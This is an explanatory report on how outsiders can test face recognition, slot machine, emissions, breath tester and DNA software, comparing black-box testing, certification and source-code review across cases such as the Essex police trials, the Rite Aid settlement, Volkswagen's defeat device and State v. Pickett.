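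A police force that wants to know how many suspects its cameras will recognise should give more weight to the Cambridge figure. The laboratory's test is better for choosing between products, because it ran Corsight's and NEC's software on the same footage. At the thresholds the laboratory highlighted, both products recognised the person in 89 per cent of walks, with seven and twelve false alerts respectively.

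The studies disagree less about differences between groups than the headlines suggest. Essex Police (2026) note that both found the software best at identifying Black men, but only the Cambridge team found the gap statistically significant. In the laboratory's test, the software recognised Black men on 94 per cent of walks and White men on 86 per cent. Chance alone would produce differences this large across all six combinations of ethnicity and sex about 15 per cent of the time. Comparing only Black and White men, using the published standard errors, lowers that figure to about 0.2 per cent, but this exaggerates the evidence because the comparison was chosen afterwards for having the widest gap. Some of the gap may also be due to location, because more Black volunteers attended the deployment at Piccadilly Circus, where the software had its highest recognition rate.

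This bias makes a wanted Black man more likely to be caught than a wanted White man, though it does not put innocent passers-by at risk. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Computer Weekly that an offender's chances of being identified "are greater if you're black".

Essex Police also say that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. The laboratory's results support this only for higher thresholds. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 180,000, the software gave false alerts on 2.7 per cent of Black women's walks and none of White people's, and the differences between groups were significant. At 55, three people triggered seven false alerts. The published rates imply that five of these came from one Black woman, who set off the system on half of her walks. Three people are too few to show whether the software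 treats groups equally.

The force's own record looks much better than either test. By February 2026 its cameras had scanned 2.59 million faces and produced 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones. The laboratory's estimate for a watchlist of 18,000, one false alert per 5,700 people, would have meant about 450 false alerts, and a watchlist a tenth of that size about 45. The difference may arise partly because many faces in a real crowd are too blurred or turned away to produce a strong match. The count may also leave out errors that operators dismissed on sight. British Transport Police's policy requires separate false alert rates before and after the operator's check, but the Essex totals do not distinguish them.

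Essex resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match, a figure that again leaves out the people the system missed.

### Half a million faces and one false match

British Transport Police began a facial recognition trial at London railway stations in February 2026. According to the force's question-and-answer page, it uses NEC's software at a threshold of 0.64, and its watchlist contains only people the force itself is looking for. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

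One false match in half a million suggests that false alerts are rare at this setting, though allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 20 million. But a single false match is almost no evidence of whether the software is biased. Suppose that one passenger in eight is Black, and that the software falsely flags Black passengers ten times as often as everyone else. A single false alert would still fall on someone who isn't Black 41 per cent of the time, so the test could easily miss even a tenfold bias.

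The trial provides even less evidence about missed matches. According to Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, the force said in August that no alert had led to a confirmed match and that it had deliberately set a high threshold. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past, or the software missed them. If it recognised 79 per cent of people, as it did at this threshold in the laboratory's test, it would miss both of two wanted people only about 4 per cent of the time. If it recognised only 20 per cent in a crowded station, thirteen wanted people would all walk past without an alert about 5 per cent of the time.

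The force could narrow this down using the "blue watchlist" described in its policy, a group of police volunteers who walk past the cameras before a deployment so that staff can count how many the system recognises. The policy acknowledges that only known subjects can provide this measurement. Its list of results to publish after each deployment includes total alerts, false alerts and faces scanned, but not the volunteers' recognition rate. With enough volunteers from each group, the force could also check whether the system misses some groups more often than others.

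According to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The force called the sample very small and said that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Even with so few alerts, this reassurance is hard to accept. If a quarter of the people scanned were Black and everyone scanned was equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be for Black people only about once in 2,400 times. The result would be unremarkable only if nearly half the crowd was Black. Black people were about 13 per cent of Londoners at the 2021 census, although the share may be higher where police put the cameras.

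The cause may be the watchlist rather than the algorithm. As in NIST's gallery searches, a group with many members on the watchlist will get more false alerts. The force could check this by comparing the makeup of its watchlists with that of the crowds it scans.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The system compared customers with a database of people the company suspected of theft or other misconduct, and sent alerts to employees' phones. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

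In December 2023, a year before its case against IntelliVision, the FTC accused the company of failing to take reasonable care. Its complaint described faults at almost every stage except the writing of the algorithm:

- Many of the tens of thousands of photographs in the database were of poor quality. They came from security cameras, employees' phones and even news stories.
- Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, or ask its suppliers for test results.
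- It did not adequately train employees or warn them that alerts could be wrong.
- It did not track how often alerts were false once the system was running.

The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly White ones. The company also used face recognition disproportionately in areas where White people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20 per cent of all its shops, but about 60 per cent of those with face recognition. Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would therefore have exposed non-White customers to more false accusations.

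Some errors would have been obvious to anyone who read the alerts. The system flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country, sometimes thousands of miles from where employees had taken the original photograph.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had run only a limited pilot that it ended years earlier. It settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bans the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and requires it to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them.

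### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By January 2025, the Washington Post had documented eight wrongful arrests that followed face recognition searches, and others have come to light since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The known cases are a minimum, because police do not always tell defendants that they used face recognition. No one can calculate an error rate from them, because there is no national record of how many searches police run.

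The first of these arrests to become public shows how a second check can fail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. A search using a blurred still from a shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives showed a line-up containing that photograph to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked him out, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

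The line-up added little independent evidence, because the software had already picked the photograph for its resemblance to the man in the video. An alibi or a phone record could have exposed the mistake. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

A more accurate algorithm would make such cases rarer, but it cannot help when the culprit is not in the gallery and the search returns a list of candidates anyway.

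### Testing on the user's own images

In *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford University propose a way to close the gap between laboratory tests and real-world use. They distinguish domain shift from what they call institutional shift, in which two organisations get different results from the same software because their staff use it differently.

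Their protocol asks vendors to describe the images they used for training and testing, and to let customers test the product through an interface. The customer labels who is in a sample of its own images and measures the error rates for each group at the threshold it intends to use. It repeats the test as the software or the images change. To measure how the software affects staff decisions, the customer compares the decisions of staff who see its output with those of staff who do not.

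Rite Aid could have done much of this with employee volunteers. It could have put security-camera stills of some of them in the database, had them and others walk into a few shops, and counted the missed and false alerts. Measuring differences between groups would have taken more people. This is the protocol's main weakness, because a single shop or small police force may never collect enough labelled faces. Several users with similar cameras could pool their tests, but each would still have to check its own staff.

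Source code would have added little in any of these cases. A reader of the code might have noticed that Rite Aid's system accepted poor photographs, but a trial upload would have shown the same thing. The police chose the Essex threshold and the rail force's watchlist, and the code would not show whether a detective checked an alibi. An investigator would learn more from the settings, the stored photographs, and a log of each alert and what staff did about it. The organisation using the system holds most of these records, so a regulator can ask for them without requiring the vendor to disclose trade secrets.

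## Certification schemes: face verification products and slot machines

Certification lets one laboratory test a product for every buyer, including those too small to run their own trials. A certification scheme adds to a test a standard with a pass mark, a laboratory whose competence someone has checked, a named version of the product, and rules for renewing or withdrawing the certificate. Certifiers of face verification products work without the source code, while slot machine regulators require it, for good reasons.

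### How the FIDO Alliance certifies face verification

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association known for its standards for passwordless login. Since 2024 it has also certified software that banks and other companies use to check new customers remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the software determines whether the two faces belong to the same person. A separate certificate covers checking whether the document is genuine.

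The certification policy from the FIDO Alliance (2024) sets out these steps:

1. The vendor applies and signs a contract with an accredited laboratory.
2. The vendor gives the laboratory the product, a test harness (software for running the product and recording its decisions), a description and a test plan. The list of required items does not include source code.
3. The laboratory tests the product on live volunteers.
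4. The laboratory reports to the vendor and to FIDO, whose specialists approve the report, reject it or ask questions.
5. The vendor pays a fee, and FIDO issues the certificate and normally adds the product to a public list.

To be accredited for a sister programme, a laboratory must comply with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Accredited Biometric Laboratories*. It must also prove that it can test biometric products, and its testers must take a course and pass an exam. FIDO reassesses each laboratory every three years.

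The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which may show its report only to the vendor and FIDO. Products that fail do not appear on the public list, whereas NIST publishes bad results too.

### Pass marks and small samples

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) prescribes a scenario evaluation, in which volunteers use the complete system. Each person makes ten attempts, with changes in lighting, pose or expression. The laboratory stores the selfies and later compares them with other people's documents to count false acceptances.

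| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the accuracy test | 25 | 100 |
| False acceptances | under 1% | under 1 in 3,000 |
| False rejections | under 7% | under 7%, or 5% if the photograph comes from the document's chip |
| Volunteers whose faces the laboratory fakes | 15 | 15 |
| Fakes accepted, for each kind of fake | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Fakes accepted, all kinds together | under 4% | under 4% |

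To pass, a product must show with a set level of statistical confidence that its error rate is below the limit. FIDO uses 80 per cent confidence instead of the more usual 95. If a product makes no errors in n comparisons, the upper bound on its error rate p is then about 1.61/n, from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.20, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three. One hundred people form 4,950 pairs, so a test with no errors gives an upper bound of 0.0325 per cent, just under the Level 2 limit of 0.0333 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound would be 0.061 per cent and the product would fail.

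At the lower confidence level, a product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would pass about one time in five, instead of one in twenty. FIDO responds that vendors aim well below the limit because they do not want to fail by bad luck. This is plausible for a careful vendor, but it makes the certificate depend on the vendor's caution.

Counting pairs also makes the test look more thorough than it is. The 300 pairs at Level 1 come from only 25 people, and if none of them has a face that the software easily confuses with others, the laboratory will not learn how common such faces are. FIDO therefore requires Level 1 vendors to attest, from their own tests, that the software wrongly accepts no more than 1 impostor in 10,000. The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows the rules and compares it with its own results, but the policy describes the self-attestation requirements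 as "checklist items", and no comprehensive analysis is expected. A Level 1 certificate therefore depends largely on the vendor's own figure for wrongly accepted impostors, the error rate that matters most to a bank.

The definition of an error also matters. Biometric Update (2025) reported that the US company Aware had achieved a false non-match rate of zero in independent testing. In the FIDO Alliance's list of certified products, Aware's false rejection rate is 3.6 per cent. Both figures can be right, because FIDO also counts cases where the software never gets a usable picture, which lock the customer out just as a failed match does.

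### What the scheme does about demographic differences

FIDO's requirements set quotas for the age, gender and skin tone of test volunteers, who must be at least 18. Comparing results between groups is optional, although Biometric Update reported when the scheme launched that it would enable vendors to demonstrate a lack of bias. A vendor who wants the comparison must pay for a test with at least 245 people, and the software must then reject fewer than 6 per cent of genuine attempts in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups.

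This evaluation covers only false rejections, so it omits differences in false positives, which NIST found in 2019 to be the larger problem. A product could pass the evaluation and still accept impostors a hundred times as often in one group as in another. The evaluation also treats women and people with dark skin as separate groups, so it could miss a failure concentrated among dark-skinned women.

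FIDO set the limit at 6 per cent so that a group with only 50 or so members would seldom fail through chance alone. This protects vendors from false alarms but gives customers less protection, because a group whose true rejection rate was slightly above 6 per cent would pass nearly half the time. FIDO's list gives no results by demographic group for any of the face verification products it shows, including those from Aware, iProov and Veriff.

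FIDO had to pick its own limit because the international standard for measuring differences between groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), contains none. Under the standard, testers must decide in advance which groups to compare, how large a difference they want to be able to detect and how many people that requires. They should not guess someone's ethnicity or gender from the photograph under test, because a distorted image could affect both the guess and the match. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how much difference is acceptable.

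Applying the standard does not require "detailed knowledge of a system's algorithms", so at least its drafters thought that testers could measure bias without the code. The standard gives no guidance on finding the causes of bias. Laboratories can now also obtain accreditation for this type of testing. Biometric Update reports that BixeLab, an Australian laboratory that tests for FIDO, received it from NIST's accreditation programme.

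People with an interest in the result usually help set the pass mark. The editors of FIDO's requirements include people from Amazon and iProov, the British company that received the first face verification certificate. FIDO's director of certification, Paul Heim, told Biometric Update that the programme was "a balancing act" and that the requirements also had to be feasible for vendors. Industry experts know the technology, so excluding them would be odd. But a limit that most vendors can already meet mainly removes the worst products from the market.

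### Fake faces

An impostor who does not resemble the victim can still attempt a presentation attack by holding a fake up to the camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video of the victim on a screen. FIDO's laboratories make 14 kinds of fake for each of 15 volunteers, 210 objects in all, and try each one ten times. They must tailor four of the 14 kinds to the product's technology.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), the standard for such tests, warns that error rates measured on one set of fakes may not apply to another. Testers cannot assemble a representative sample of fakes, as they can of people, because attackers keep inventing new ones. The standard also shows why an average can mislead. Suppose a laboratory tests two systems with ten kinds of fake, a hundred times each. One system catches 90 per cent of the attacks overall but misses every attack of one kind. The other catches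 85 per cent of every kind. The first has the better average, but anyone who discovers which kind it misses can get in every time.

FIDO deals with this by limiting the errors for each kind of fake, and both of those systems would fail. The limit still allows a kind of fake to succeed in 10 of 150 attempts. FIDO lets a user try at most five times, so an attacker whose fake works at that rate would get in 29 per cent of the time, assuming each try is independent. The certified products on FIDO's list do better. Aware's accepted 1.05 per cent of fakes, or 22 of the standard 2,100 attempts, and iProov's accepted none.

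Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a stored or computer-generated video straight into the software. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover these injection attacks, according to ISO's summary of the standard. FIDO requires the vendor to describe its defences in writing, but the laboratory checks only that the document meets the requirement. iProov (2025) reports that an accredited laboratory has separately tested its product against a new European standard for these attacks. Until FIDO requires a similar test, its certificate is weak evidence that a product can resist them.

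### Age estimation: results without a pass mark

NIST tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Unlike FIDO, it publishes results continually and leaves others to decide which results are good enough. One of its measures simulates a shop that asks for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. In this measure, a false positive is a person aged 14 to 17 whom the software judges to be over 25.

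In the first results, from May 2024, the false positive rate on one set of official photographs ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 per cent, according to Biometric Update. Two years later the lowest rate was 1.7 per cent, for the German company Dermalog (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). The margin of error was one percentage point either way, so if a regulator set the limit at 2 per cent, this test could not show with confidence that even the best algorithm met it.

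Britain's Ofcom requires online age checks to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but its 2025 guidance set no numerical limit. Germany's youth media commission has instead asked for a safety margin, so that software guarding adult content admits only people whose estimated age is several years over 18. A wider margin keeps out more children but also forces more young adults to show a document. NIST can measure both effects, but how to balance them is a political question. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithms tested as prototypes, so a regulator relying on NIST's figures would still have to find out which software a website runs.

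### Why slot machine regulators read the code

A slot machine is a small computer that draws random numbers and looks up the prize. In most regulated markets, the manufacturer submits the source code to a laboratory, which reads it and builds the program itself. If the result is byte-for-byte identical to the program the manufacturer wants to sell, the laboratory knows it has read the right code. It then calculates the program's hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value. An inspector on the casino floor can compare the hash of an installed program with the approved hash.

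Gambling regulators also test outputs. Nevada, for example, applies a statistical test to the random selection process and requires machines to have a theoretical return of at least 75 per cent of the money wagered. But some probabilities are too small to measure by playing. If a machine has three reels, each with 256 equally likely positions, and only one position on each counts towards the jackpot, the chance of winning it is 1 in 256³, or about 1 in 16.8 million. Someone with the code can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities for the three reels. A tester without it would need some 50 million plays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single jackpot, which would take more than nine years at 600 plays an hour.

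A laboratory can run a copy of the program much faster than a gambler can play, but it would still struggle to find behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. Suppose a machine pays out after a secret sequence of 20 bets, each of one to five coins. There are 5²⁰ such sequences, or about 95 trillion. At a million random plays a second, a tester would need about three years on average to hit the right one, and would then have to notice that the win was not luck.

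In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer at Nevada's gambling regulator, rigged machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular order. Eddie Tipton, the security director of an American lottery association, wrote a random number generator that became predictable on three dates a year, and used it to fix draws in five states between 2005 and 2011. Tests on any other day would have shown nothing wrong. In the source code, a condition that depends on the date stands out because it has no legitimate purpose there.

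Some frauds can be detected without the code. In 1989 Nevada regulators acted against American Coin, whose video poker machines withheld the top hand, a royal flush, from players who bet the maximum. That hand normally comes up about once in 40,000 deals, so 120,000 deals at the maximum bet would probably have exposed the trick. Inspectors with access to code can still miss a fraud. An outside laboratory had inspected and passed Tipton's program, and investigators found the extra instructions only years later, by taking apart a copy of the compiled program.

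The main difference between the two industries is that people write a slot machine's odds as explicit rules, which other people can read, whereas a face recognition network learns its behaviour in training. The motives for cheating also differ, since a rigged slot machine pays the cheat directly. But the ordinary software around a face recognition network could also contain a secret rule, such as one that accepts anybody who shows the camera a certain pattern. FIDO's tests with 25 or 100 volunteers would almost certainly miss it. A buyer who fears sabotage, such as a border agency, has the same reason as a casino regulator to want the code.

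### Is this the version the laboratory tested?

A certificate is worth little if the product sold differs from the one tested. FIDO relies mostly on the vendor to report changes. After a significant software update or the discovery of a security flaw, the vendor must send FIDO an analysis of the effects, and FIDO decides whether the product needs more testing. Certificates last three years, with a six-month grace period. FIDO can suspend a certificate earlier, and it does so by removing the product from its list without an announcement.

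This works if vendors are honest and judge correctly which updates are significant. An engineer might, for example, treat retraining a network as routine maintenance. Customers also cannot always tell from a certificate which version was tested. iProov's certificate from the FIDO Alliance (2024) gives only the product's name, and the version tested, 9.0.3, appears in the public list instead. On the same list, Veriff's certificate for checking documents covers a version called "Custom-full-auto-3-Ingenium-Testing-FIDO-v1". Ingenium is the laboratory, and customers cannot tell from the version's name whether they use the same software.

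If an inspector can open a machine, a hash can confirm that the program inside is the approved one, provided that the instrument calculating the hash can be trusted. Harris planted his rigged programs by tampering with the equipment that his colleagues used to check machines. A hash proves even less for an online service, because the software runs on the vendor's servers, which could report the approved hash while running something else.

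Outsiders can check whether an online service has changed by testing it again. A laboratory could submit the same secret set of photographs every month and compare the answers with the original ones. If the service returns precise similarity scores, even a slight retraining would probably change some of them. If it returns only "accept" or "reject", the laboratory needs many borderline pairs to detect a change. FIDO's rules for its sister programme, which certifies biometric parts of phones and other devices, allow something similar. After a major change to the matching software, the laboratory can rerun the stored data from the earlier test, as long as the vendor has never received it. However, a vendor who recognises the test photographs can defeat repeat testing by sending them to the old version.

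A vendor can use cryptography to prove that an individual answer came from the model a laboratory tested. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and the laboratory tests the committed model. The vendor can later attach a zero-knowledge proof to any answer, showing that the committed weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

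Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights took up to 15 minutes, while the run itself would ordinarily take about a second. The proof was small, at under 200 kilobytes. Face recognition networks are far smaller and quicker to prove, but a proof for every face that passes a street camera would still require a great deal of computation.

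A buyer may not need a proof for every answer. Suppose the vendor has to commit to each answer as it gives it, and the buyer later picks 300 at random and demands proofs for them. A vendor who used a different model for 1 per cent of answers would escape detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Substitution would therefore be risky even if the vendor had to provide proofs for only a small fraction of its answers.

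Such a proof establishes which model gave an answer, but not whether the model is accurate or fair, or whether the picture came from a real camera. The vendor can still change the threshold if the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses rounded whole-number arithmetic, so the laboratory has to test that version too. For software that customers install themselves, an ordinary hash can identify the model with almost no computation, and FIDO could add the hash to its public list without seeing the source code.

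## Software whose code was read: diesel cars, breath testers and DNA analysis

Slot machine regulators read the code before a machine goes on sale. With diesel cars, breath testers and DNA programs, outsiders examined the software only after years of use, because of a scandal or a court case. Programmers wrote the rules in these products by hand, without machine learning. The cases are useful here because people both tested the products from the outside and read their code, and each method found things the other had missed.

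### Volkswagen's emissions

A car's official emissions test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile. One of the main American tests lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. A fixed profile makes results comparable, but it also lets the manufacturer know in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

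In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had engineers at West Virginia University use portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat had both passed on the dynamometer, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

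The engineers published their results in May 2014, and California's regulator began to investigate. In December Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update meant to solve the problem. The regulator tested updated cars on the road and on a laboratory driving cycle of its own design, and emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and on 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused it of using a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

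All the evidence before the admission came from black-box testing. The official test had missed the problem because it never varied. Repeating it would only have produced more passes, whereas a single drive on an ordinary road was enough to raise suspicion.

### How the cars recognised a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later explained the mechanism. They analysed firmware, the compiled program inside the engine's Bosch-made control unit, without having the source code. They got many of the firmware files from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and they also used Bosch technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online.

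The software kept track of whether a test might be under way in a variable with the innocent name of "acoustic condition". It worked roughly as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software assumed that the car was on a test, provided that temperatures and air pressure were within very wide limits.
2. It tracked how far the car had travelled and how much time had passed.
3. It compared these figures with several pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered at each moment of a test.
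4. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software ruled out a test and changed the engine's settings. In many versions it changed how much exhaust gas went back into the engine, which affects the output of nitrogen oxides.

In some cases the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

The software had five pairs of curves in 2007 and ten by 2014. Firmware dated December 2014, when California was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel. For some of the curves, the software concluded that the car was not being tested if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, because a car on test rollers doesn't need to be steered.

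Contag and colleagues then wrote a program that searched firmware for such curves. It completed its analysis of 924 files, averaging less than two minutes per file, and found the mechanism in 406. In 73 of those, every pair of curves held dummy values that no journey could match.

Source code alone would have revealed less than this. The evidence suggests Bosch wrote the logic and Volkswagen supplied the curves as settings. Someone with only Bosch's code would have seen that the software compared each journey with some curves, but not that the curves matched official tests or whether a particular car model used them.

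The search program could also miss other defeat devices, because it looked only for Volkswagen's method. Contag and colleagues found a different defeat device in the Fiat 500X by hand. It relied on a timer, since official tests are short. A tester could expose a timer by running the car for longer than usual. In the early 1990s General Motors used an even simpler signal, the air conditioning. Its Cadillacs burned a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and official tests took place with it off.

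High emissions in a road test do not prove cheating. After the scandal the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 per cent exceeded the limit, by an average factor of more than six. Many manufacturers replied that the law allowed their software to reduce emission controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine.

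To judge that defence, a regulator needs to know what triggers the change and why. ICCT (2016) explains that American rules require manufacturers to list every such device, justify it and state what it senses. A regulator can check this outside-the-box information by testing. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls through vehicle tests alone.

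### The breath tester in State v. Chun

In New Jersey, a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more is enough by itself to make a driver guilty of drunk driving. Police measured it with the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. The machine measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, in which alcohol reacts to produce an electric current. It takes two breaths, and a third if the readings disagree too much. It then reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops the third decimal place, so 0.079 becomes 0.07.

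Twenty drivers challenged Draeger's breath tester. The company refused to disclose the source code, so the retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples of known alcohol content. He found it reliable in February 2007. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court acknowledged the "considerable force" of the argument that a machine which consistently measures known samples correctly needs no further explanation.

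Draeger then joined the case, and the court decided that people facing conviction should be able to have the code analysed. In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court said the drivers would have to pay for the analysis. In the end each side chose and paid its own software firm.

The two firms reached different conclusions. The drivers' reviewer was Base One Technologies, according to a defence lawyer quoted in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*. Their expert reported thousands of programming errors and an outdated style that left too much room for mistakes. The court dismissed nearly all of this as a matter of style or theory and examined four features of the code:

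- **An overflow error.** Three breaths produce six readings, but the programmer had reserved space for only four, and the program corrupted the fuel cell reading from the second breath. If that was the lowest reading, the machine overlooked it. Suppose it was 0.079 and the next lowest acceptable reading was 0.081. The correct result would be 0.07, but the machine would report 0.08, enough for a conviction.
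- **A correction for ageing fuel cells.** An old cell reads too low. When the machine detected this, it raised the fuel cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that and the infrared reading. The two measurements were therefore not independent, as Draeger had claimed.
- **An unusual averaging method.** The program gave more weight to the end of each breath. The court accepted this because air from deep in the lungs reflects blood alcohol best.
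- **A disabled safeguard.** Someone had switched off a function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The court wanted it back, but saw no evidence that its absence could produce a false reading.

Of the four, only the overflow could produce a wrong result, and Draeger's own expert found it. Neither side's reviewer noticed the fuel cell correction. The court learned of it when the Draeger programmer responsible for the code mentioned it near the end of his testimony. An expert can read an entire program and still miss what part of it does, and questioning the person who maintains the code may be quicker.

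The drivers argued that one hidden correction might mean there were others. The court answered by pointing to the machine's outputs. The machine measured known samples correctly, and its fuel cell reading was sometimes higher than its infrared reading, which would not happen if the program always raised the fuel cell reading towards the infrared one.

The fault that probably affected the most cases could also be found without the source code. A newer version of the software had doubled the permitted difference between readings, which the State's forensic scientists wanted because it meant fewer third breath samples. Results from two areas showed that third samples had almost disappeared under the new version. Before any outsider saw the code, the retired judge had recommended reducing the permitted difference.

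In March 2008 the court ruled that the machine was reliable, subject to conditions. The State had to recalculate the results in every pending case and could not use any result outside the stricter range as proof of guilt. Draeger had to fix the overflow and restore the safeguard. The State also had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, print the software version on each report, and announce future software changes in enough detail for the public to understand them.

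Later problems in New Jersey came from outside the code. A police sergeant had skipped a required temperature check when calibrating machines, which put more than 20,000 results in doubt. The New Jersey Supreme Court asked an official to establish which counties were affected, and the court's *State v. Thomas Zingis* describes the official's 370-page report.

The review also covered only one model. Draeger discontinued it, and in January 2023 the State had to return to court over the replacement, the Alcotest 9510. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*, the court eventually dismissed that litigation and let the delayed cases proceed. In Massachusetts, a defence lawyer and a computer expert had already analysed the 9510's code and concluded that it could inflate results. The law firm Dolan Zimmerman (2018) reports that a court rejected their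 findings and held that the machine was reliable if properly calibrated.

### New York's DNA program

A weapon may carry traces of DNA from several people that are too faint or mixed for an analyst to separate. Laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unrelated person did. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed.

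The software examines a number of locations in the DNA, called loci, and multiplies the results:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program for this, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in thousands of prosecutions. In one case, a federal judge gave the defence access to the source code. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found that the program sometimes discarded a locus with no warning to the user. It did so when the DNA variants found at that locus together made up at least 97 per cent of those in a population.

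Discarding a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. Suppose three loci give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1. The third points away from the suspect, and the combined ratio is 20. Discarding the third raises the combined ratio to 200. Discarding a locus that points towards the suspect would lower it instead, so the step could help or harm a defendant.

The laboratory had added the step after validating the program. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019), which Adams co-wrote, criticises developers of DNA software for failing to tell oversight bodies about substantial changes in method. The medical examiner's office defended its program, which it had replaced with the commercial program STRmix at the start of 2017.

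### State v. Pickett: are validation studies enough?

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis could not interpret the traces on the gun. Prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the gun and the mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the program's reliability before trial.

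Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, argued that the code was irrelevant. The company had published its method, and more than 30 validation studies and other publications supported the program. In a typical validation study, scientists mix DNA from known people and check whether the program gives high ratios to contributors and low ratios to other people. Perlin added that the defence could test the program online, and that reading its 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

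*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the New Jersey Appellate Division, rejected this argument. The judges objected that Perlin had taken part in the studies, and that none of them independently checked whether the software correctly carried out the published method. A panel of scientific advisers to the US president had called for that check in 2016. Upturn (2020), a technology policy group, had pointed out in a brief that TrueAllele's developer had changed the program since every one of the studies, so the studies could not rule out errors in the version used against Pickett.

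Courts in other states had accepted TrueAllele without access to its code. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey judges called these decisions a "house of cards" because later courts had repeated an early ruling without examining its reasoning.

Validation studies also leave room for doubt because very high likelihood ratios take so many comparisons to check. By the definition of a likelihood ratio, if the program's model is right, the ratios for people who did not contribute to a sample average at most 1. No more than one in a million of these people can then score a million or higher, because otherwise those scores alone would push the average above 1. To confirm this, a laboratory would need, by the rule of three, about three million comparisons with non-contributors, none scoring that high. For a ratio of a billion, it would need about three billion. Laboratories can test with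 computer-generated DNA profiles, but these rest on assumptions that may also be wrong.

Validation studies on real samples are still necessary. Reading the code can show whether the program carries out the published method, but not whether the method correctly describes how DNA behaves in a laboratory.

One of the court's examples is weaker than the rest. The judges wrote that analysts had found errors in STRmix after a court forced its makers to reveal the code. Less than two weeks later, STRmix (2021) said in a statement that some of the information about its program in the briefs supporting Pickett was incorrect.

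The court ordered access under a protective order, which lets named experts examine a trade secret but makes them face penalties if they disclose it. A defendant must first show a specific need for the code, and Pickett had done so. According to Criminal Legal News, the judges wanted the order to be backed by strong penalties and mentioned criminal contempt and the suspension of lawyers' licences.

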